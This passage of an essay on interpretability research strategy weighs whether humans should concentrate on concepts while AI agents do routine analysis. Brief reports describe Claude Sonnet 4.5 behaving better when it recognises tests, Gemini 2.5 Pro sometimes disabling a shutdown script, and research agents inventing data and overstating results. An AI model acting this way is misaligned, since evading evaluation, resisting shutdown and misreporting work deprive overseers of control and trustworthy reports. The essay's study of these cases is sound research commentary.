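The best-known objections mostly concern this step from neurons to whole models. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the views of three critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch and thinks it leaves the underlying problems as hard as before, though he wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the field's success stories were multiplying fast. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than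 0.01% of leading models' inner workings, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A researcher can learn from a good label when a neuron fires, but not how all the active neurons together produce an answer. Cammarata has replied that some readers took the claims too far, that the good news is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The criticism that the essay was a hunch was fair in October, when Cammarata also called it a working hypothesis, but it is less fair now that Tigges and colleagues have published their measurements.

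A person would have to consider a large number of neurons, and the number grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if their loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The study also found that Goodfire's sparsity result leaves out a block that is active on every token. Including that block raises the share of active neurons that the same model keeps under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%.

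Part of the cleanness may also come from the router in a mixture-of-experts model. If the router sends sports articles to one block, that block's neurons will look specialised in sport regardless of what they compute. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied.

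testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different problem. People want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in situations nobody has tried, but a description of a neuron reflects only the text that researchers used to write it. A neuron that looks clean on ordinary prompts might do something else on a rare trigger. Tigges and colleagues went a little way beyond their data by writing texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Such texts show what else activates a neuron in the way its description predicts, and they could easily miss a second job that the description leaves out.

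Superposition may also occur in one part of a network and not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, believes that something like it occurs in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, which all write to a residual stream of only 768 numbers. Linsefors doubts that MLP neurons use superposition as well, because having it everywhere would create too much interference. On this view, Cammarata is largely right about neurons, but autoencoders are still useful in the residual stream.

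Nobody outside Goodfire has yet checked the 90% figure. inneratom-ai have announced a labelling study that will.

### The price of a wrong concept

If Cammarata is right, a person rethought evidence that had been public for six years and changed what every later label and circuit should describe. AI agents helped with the tracing, but none proposed the new interpretation. The case gives supporters of front-loading a very strong example of a human concept that redirects a field.

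But superposition was a human concept too, and the people who proposed it were among the best researchers in the field. Ord's argument for setting a course early also implies that a change in the wrong direction does more harm the earlier it happens. If the field had been larger in 2020, with most of its people working on theory, it might just have built more theory on the example of the car and the dogs.

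The 100-researcher model can put a rough figure on the danger. When AI is late with concepts, the front-loading team scores 392, from 320 researcher-years of concept work and 480 of routine work. Suppose there are two rival ontologies, exactly one is right, and routine work in the wrong one is worthless. If the team is two-thirds sure of its favourite and puts all its routine work there, it can expect a value of 261. Dividing that work equally guarantees

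$$\sqrt{320 \times 240} \approx 277.$$

The team does better to divide its work until it is about 71% sure.

That advice might not have helped in 2023, because by Cammarata's account the evidence had convinced much of the field, but a fair comparison might have. Arora and colleagues' comparison needed no new theory of features, only someone willing to check whether neurons had been measured in the right place. Looking for a second circuit like the one with the car and the dogs would also have been routine. A team could ask agents to keep running such checks on whatever ontology its theorists currently favour.

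The checks are useful only if they can fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a study in which standard brain-scan analysis appeared to find social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper reports that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Finding plausible features was therefore weak evidence for superposition, just as finding plausible neurons is weak evidence against it unless they beat a random baseline.

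How much the field has lost also depends on what people wanted from it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that steering a model with neurons works about as well as steering it with trained methods, but that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on examples. Someone who only needs a detector can use such a classifier, and so loses little by having the wrong ontology. Google DeepMind's team had already turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems by December 2025, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes.

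### Concepts that come from looking at neurons

Cammarata reached the new view "after many months studying neurons and circuits". The old view had come from similar work, when Cammarata and Olah followed one circuit through InceptionV1. Both times, someone noticed something odd while doing what counts as routine analysis. This is a serious objection to front-loading, because if theorists get their ideas from studying neurons, giving that work to AI may leave them with nothing to theorise about.

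Supporters can reply that AI lets a person look at far more. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, and one person working eight-hour days would need nearly 14 years to look at each for a minute. Agents can go through them, sort them by what they seem to do, and bring the strangest ones to a theorist. Cammarata's own work partly followed this approach, and Tigges and colleagues handed the descriptions over to agents. A person can easily mistake one circuit for a general rule, as happened in 2019, but can test the rule by asking agents to look for a hundred more.

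However, AI had already widened the search once, and the result was misleading. The 2023 OpenAI project examined neurons on a scale no human team could have matched, and its 1.7% figure made the case for abandoning neurons look stronger. But its methods were poor at recognising what neurons do, so more of the same labelling would have produced the same answer with more confidence. For example, the automated description of when the "John" neuron fires doesn't mention John. An agent that sorted neurons by these descriptions would probably have filed it under several unrelated subjects, and a theorist reading the summary would have counted one more polysemantic neuron.

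So theorists need to see raw examples as well as summaries, and to choose some of them without an agent's help. They also need enough practice to suspect the tool when a result looks strange. A team can still do much more of one kind of work than the other. Suppose each of the front-loading team's 80 theorists spends one day a week examining neurons by hand, and that day counts as routine work. When AI is late with concepts, the team's score falls from 392 to 373, still well above the even team's 346. The day makes up for this loss if it makes the theorists' remaining concept work about 10% more useful.

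## How research groups divide the work now, and what forecasts say about timing

Concentrating human researchers on concepts would move them from tasks with quick, measurable results to theory. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025, it announced that it would stop trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and would work on problems where experiments can soon show whether a method helps.

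### Why Google DeepMind changed direction

One reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team spent much of 2024 on them and judged them by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations from a few features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell what a smaller error was good for. It learned more from testing concrete predictions, such as that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, which they mostly did not. Autoencoders did help researchers find things they hadn't thought to look for, such as signals for whether a model knows facts about something. The team decided that the technique was useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it.

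The other reason was that models had started to do things worth explaining. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of an audit at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on the company's usual alignment tests, because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations related to this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features worked no better. The DeepMind team notes that subtracting the direction could have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it, if the direction also contained something related to misbehaviour, but doubts that this happened.

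DeepMind's interpretability team now typically starts a project from a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Researchers then pick a *proxy task*, on which they can measure progress with today's models, and try the simplest methods first. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, they read its written reasoning. The cause seemed to be confusion over which of two instructions took priority, and once the prompt made that clear, the model always complied. The team still allows open-ended exploration, but aims to know within two weeks whether an idea is working. It wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that would be useful in two to five.

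### Better than other people, or better than AI

The team argues that interpretability researchers should work where they have a comparative advantage. These researchers know how to manipulate a model's internals, investigate one behaviour in depth and test rival hypotheses. DeepMind has found that these skills transfer well to safety problems outside traditional interpretability.

This argument is based on how interpretability researchers compare with other safety researchers, whereas the case for front-loading is based on how people compare with AI. The two comparisons can lead to opposite advice. If people do all the work, someone who is better than their colleagues at steering models should spend their time steering. Once agents can try fifty steering methods overnight, that person may contribute more by deciding what steering should achieve. Proxy tasks provide the kind of feedback that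 let agents at Anthropic beat human baselines, so people who follow DeepMind's advice are working where agents are likely to catch up first. DeepMind's list of the field's successes already includes investigations systematic enough for agents to carry out.

The two approaches are compatible on how to choose tasks, though. The DeepMind team tells researchers to ask whether success on a proxy would convince them that they had made progress on the goal. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Noticing this is concept work on criteria, and the argument from verification is also a reason to do such work early. The approaches conflict over long theoretical projects with no checkpoints. DeepMind compares basic science without clear milestones to "fumbling in the dark".

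The team's disappointment is weaker evidence against such projects than it may seem. Researchers who try to improve an autoencoder's reconstruction score assume that its features are the right parts to divide a model into. If Cammarata is right about superposition, that assumption is wrong, and the field needed better concepts. But supporters of front-loading also have to explain how theorists would have found this out sooner. DeepMind's proxy tasks exposed weaknesses that did not show up in reconstruction scores.

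Critics of the new approach think it will filter out important discoveries. One commenter on DeepMind's post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to work within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that under this approach, work survives if it beats simpler methods on a metric, whether or not it produces understanding. DeepMind accepts that some people in the field should follow their curiosity, though its own researchers disagree about how many. It thinks too many already do so because they enjoy it, but finds it hard to tell whether reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

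### Groups that still want deeper understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defends the older goal of fully explaining a model's mechanism. Gao compares current methods to finding a software fault by printing out one value at a time, where each experiment reveals a little and the overall picture can mislead. A full explanation would be more like a debugger, which exposes many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to look very different from today's, and argues that researchers who don't know why a safety method works won't be able to tell when it is about to stop working.

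Gao thinks the field is making progress. Each of the 26 attention heads in the Mary and John circuit has 64 channels, whereas Gao's team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A person can often fully understand one of these smaller circuits in a day. However, the team found them in new models trained to be interpretable, and has not yet shown that existing models can be simplified in the same way.

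Like DeepMind, Gao wants measurable feedback. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests that researchers can devise. Gao hopes to design good metrics, raise the scores step by step and eventually produce a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. Agents could do much of the work of raising the scores, which would leave people to design the metrics. One respondent to Gao comes close to recommending front-loading. The respondent suggests judging a line of research by where ten years of effort and a lot of AI labour could take it, and adds that work done now may prepare for that automation. Another respondent doubts that anyone could fully understand a large model, because it contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind.

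The Alignment Research Center is closer to pure theory. It is looking for a mathematical definition of an explanation, based on *heuristic arguments*. A heuristic argument estimates how a network will behave from its structure, but unlike a proof, it can be overturned by new considerations. For example, if one neuron is active on a tenth of inputs and another on a fifth, with no known connection between them, the default estimate is that they are active together on 2% of inputs. If someone then notices that they respond to the same word, the estimate goes up. A good theory of this kind could let a program score explanations that now need an expert. The second reply to Gao expresses scepticism about this approach too, because networks contain backup components and heads that work against the right answer, which make such estimates hard in practice.

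Interpretability researchers broadly agree that their concepts need work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) calls for conceptual as well as practical improvements to the field's methods. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and many other places wrote it, including Nanda. DeepMind is therefore unlikely to have changed direction because it considered the existing concepts good enough.

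### What Goodfire hands to agents

Goodfire's stated plan front-loads human work on concepts, but it also bets that computing power can replace some of that work. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Eric Ho writes that the field still needs breakthroughs on the geometry of representations, on attention and on how representations relate to computations. Ho wants language models to take over the tedious sorting and labelling, and also hopes for methods that use large amounts of computation to reveal a model's structure without researchers imposing their preconceptions.

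By October 2025, all of Goodfire's researchers and engineers were using AI tools daily. In an early test, Goodfire gave its research agent, Scribe, a genomics model called Evo 2, an autoencoder for it, the genome of a bacterium and some example code, and asked it to find interesting features. Scribe found a feature that is active on the genes for ribosomal RNA, but people had already published that feature. Goodfire has also used agents to look for the neurons that let GPT-2 recite the digits of pi, and to make an image generator draw smiling faces. In each case, people supplied the question and at least some of the concepts. Agents have more say over follow-up experiments, because Goodfire finds their proposals surprisingly good.

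People check the results, since the agents' reports tend to be too optimistic. Agents sometimes invent data when a bug stops them from getting real data. They also describe poor scores as meaningful, or accept an accuracy of 100% that is obviously due to an error. Goodfire has other agents look for such problems during or after an experiment, and GPT-5 once caught a mistake in code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. But an agent also has to decide when to give up and accept a negative result, which Goodfire considers a matter of intuition that researchers build with experience. Much of the necessary background is also in old chat threads and people's memories of what failed.

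As a result, researchers spend more time planning, writing down their reasoning and supervising, much as the head of a laboratory does. Goodfire has not published figures on how much time this leaves for theory.

### Oxford's plan to put other experts in charge

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (January 2026), Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford proposes a different division of labour. Barez sets out eight research questions that together would lead to a system for people who know nothing about interpretability. For example, a doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis would ask the system for the reason. The system would report in medical terms which features and pathways produced the diagnosis, and the doctor could correct a faulty assumption. An agent would then find the components responsible, compare several ways of editing them, predict the side effects,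 change the model permanently and test the result.

The agent would choose the tools and the level of abstraction, choices that front-loading leaves to people. Interpretability researchers would still have to build the system and define its standard of success. Barez proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps an expert catch errors. This standard gives theorists a clear target and doesn't require everyone to agree about features or neurons.

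However, experts also make mistakes. In one of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The doctor corrects the model by telling it to give more weight to jet lag. But breathlessness after a long flight can also be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, which is far more dangerous. A permanent edit based on the doctor's correction could make the model worse in the cases that matter most. The system, which is still only a plan, would therefore need checks on the experts as well as on the agent.

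### How many people there are to move

Ho guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time, so a few dozen people switching jobs would greatly change the field. The best public count by organisation is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and publications.

| Organisation | Estimated full-time staff, 2025 |
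|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 |
| Goodfire | 29 |
| Transluce | 15 |
| David Bau's group | 12 |
| Timaeus | 8 |
| Five smaller groups | 18 |
| Total classed as interpretability | 122 |

McAleese gives each organisation a single category, so the total is rough. It leaves out the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, because those companies' 30 and 15 safety researchers are in other categories, and it may include people at Anthropic who do other safety work. McAleese lists the four people at the Alignment Research Center under theory. McAleese has repeatedly had to raise the figures for past years, so a commenter infers that the current ones may be 50–100% too low. Wiblin puts the field at "hundreds" of researchers in the introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

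A fifth of 122 is about 24 people, or about 49 if the true total is twice as high. Even 24 would be six times the staff of the Alignment Research Center. In the 100-researcher model, moving a fifth of the people from routine work to concepts does about 10% better than an even split if AI is late, and about 4% worse if AI is early and nobody moves back.

It matters a lot which people move. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs fellowships for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said the shortage was of senior people who can supervise others. Suppose a quarter of the 122 are senior and each supervises three juniors. If 24 of these 30 or so seniors stopped supervising to work on theory, only about six would be left to supervise more than 90 juniors. If 24 juniors moved instead, supervision would continue, but the field's least experienced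 people would be doing its hardest work.

No published figures show how the 122 divide their time between concepts and routine analysis, so nobody knows how far the field is from an 80/20 split. Hiring gives a hint, as the organisations that MATS interviewed mostly want "iterators", who quickly run experiments on an established agenda. But most of the technical ones believe something close to the premise. They expect "connectors", who create new research paradigms, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over the day-to-day experiments.

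### How newcomers learn judgment

DeepMind's experience suggests that interpretability researchers' skills remain useful when they move to practical safety problems. Moving towards theory may be harder. DeepMind says that open-ended exploration takes more research taste than work with a clear task. It advises researchers to do focused work first if their explorations keep failing, because that work builds skills that will help them explore later. If agents take over the focused work, newcomers will lose the usual way to develop research taste.

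The change may already have begun in engineering. The people MATS interviewed said that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior engineers do, because they can tell when code is badly designed. Juniors often accept AI-written code that someone has to rewrite later. The organisations also expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Concentrating human researchers on concepts could therefore work well for one generation of theorists but leave nobody to replace them.

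A team could keep some routine work for training. Newcomers might explain networks whose circuits are already known, then check their answers against those circuits. They could also predict the result of each knockout before an agent runs it. With an agent running fifty knockouts a day, a newcomer could test far more predictions, and learn why some were wrong, than by doing the experiments by hand. A senior person would still need to discuss the surprising cases with them, so this would reduce the shortage of mentors but not end it.

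Predictions about automation also influence which field newcomers choose. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* (2026), by someone entering AI safety, ranks interpretability second of ten fields because its results are easy to check. The writer expects new interpretability methods to need human insight, but now leans towards governance, evaluations and building organisations as safer careers. If many people reason this way, interpretability will lose potential theorists because its routine work is easy to automate.

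### What forecasters got wrong

Forecasts of how long AI will need people for concept work are mostly indirect. Africa extrapolates from the length of task that AI can complete alone, measured by how long a person would need, though length is a poor guide to whether a task needs a new idea. In the middle case, AI handles tasks of four to five days by April 2027, which Africa expects to be enough to hand over open-ended experimental work but not a full research cycle. If the length doubles every 90 days, AI handles tasks of 15 to 18 days by April 2027, and researchers are mostly managing AI by the middle of that year. The forecast of whether people will still be doing much of the research is therefore sensitive to modest changes in the growth rate.

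Past forecasts give reason to distrust confident claims that AI progress will be slow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that most forecasts in a separate set were close. The table gives examples from both.

| Who made the forecast | What they predicted | What happened |
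|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Forecasters covered by Epoch AI (median) | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
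| Forecasters covered by Epoch AI (median) | 62% on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by the end of 2025 | 82% |

The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

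Todd wrongly gave AI only a 7% chance of solving an important open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. Todd's explanation was partly that he had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small. The case for having humans work on concepts while AI does the routine analysis also assumes a large gap between the two kinds of work.

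It could still be large in interpretability, where nobody has stated the goal as precisely as mathematicians state a conjecture. Most of the surprises in Todd's comparison were on scored tests. Forecasters sometimes did well where there was no such test. For example, they expected little effect on employment or economic output so far. None of these exercises included a question about when AI will originate research directions. The organisations that expect connectors to become more valuable are implicitly assuming that AI won't replace connectors within two years, but MATS has not formally checked how its interviewees' 2024 predictions turned out.

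The record of underestimates can lower a team's confidence that AI will be late with concepts, but it doesn't show when AI will catch up. A team that starts out 75% sure has odds of three to one. If it thinks such a run of underestimates is twice as likely if AI will be early, the odds fall to three to two, or 60%. If it thinks the run is four times as likely, its confidence falls to 43%. That is below the 51% required to justify front-loading in the 100-researcher model when nobody can change jobs, but far above the 8% required when everyone can. The team shouldn't count each underestimated benchmark as separate evidence, because the underestimates have a common cause. Todd, for example, was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and it did.

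AI could also arrive sooner than expected but master concepts only after people need the explanations. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up most research on AI capabilities tenfold before it does the same for safety research, which has less clear feedback and depends more on new insights. The author spent about a week on this forecast and stresses its uncertainty. If it is right, people will have to supply many of the concepts themselves, with less time to do it. A theorist planning a three-year project would then do well to produce something usable in the first year, such as a better test for explanations.
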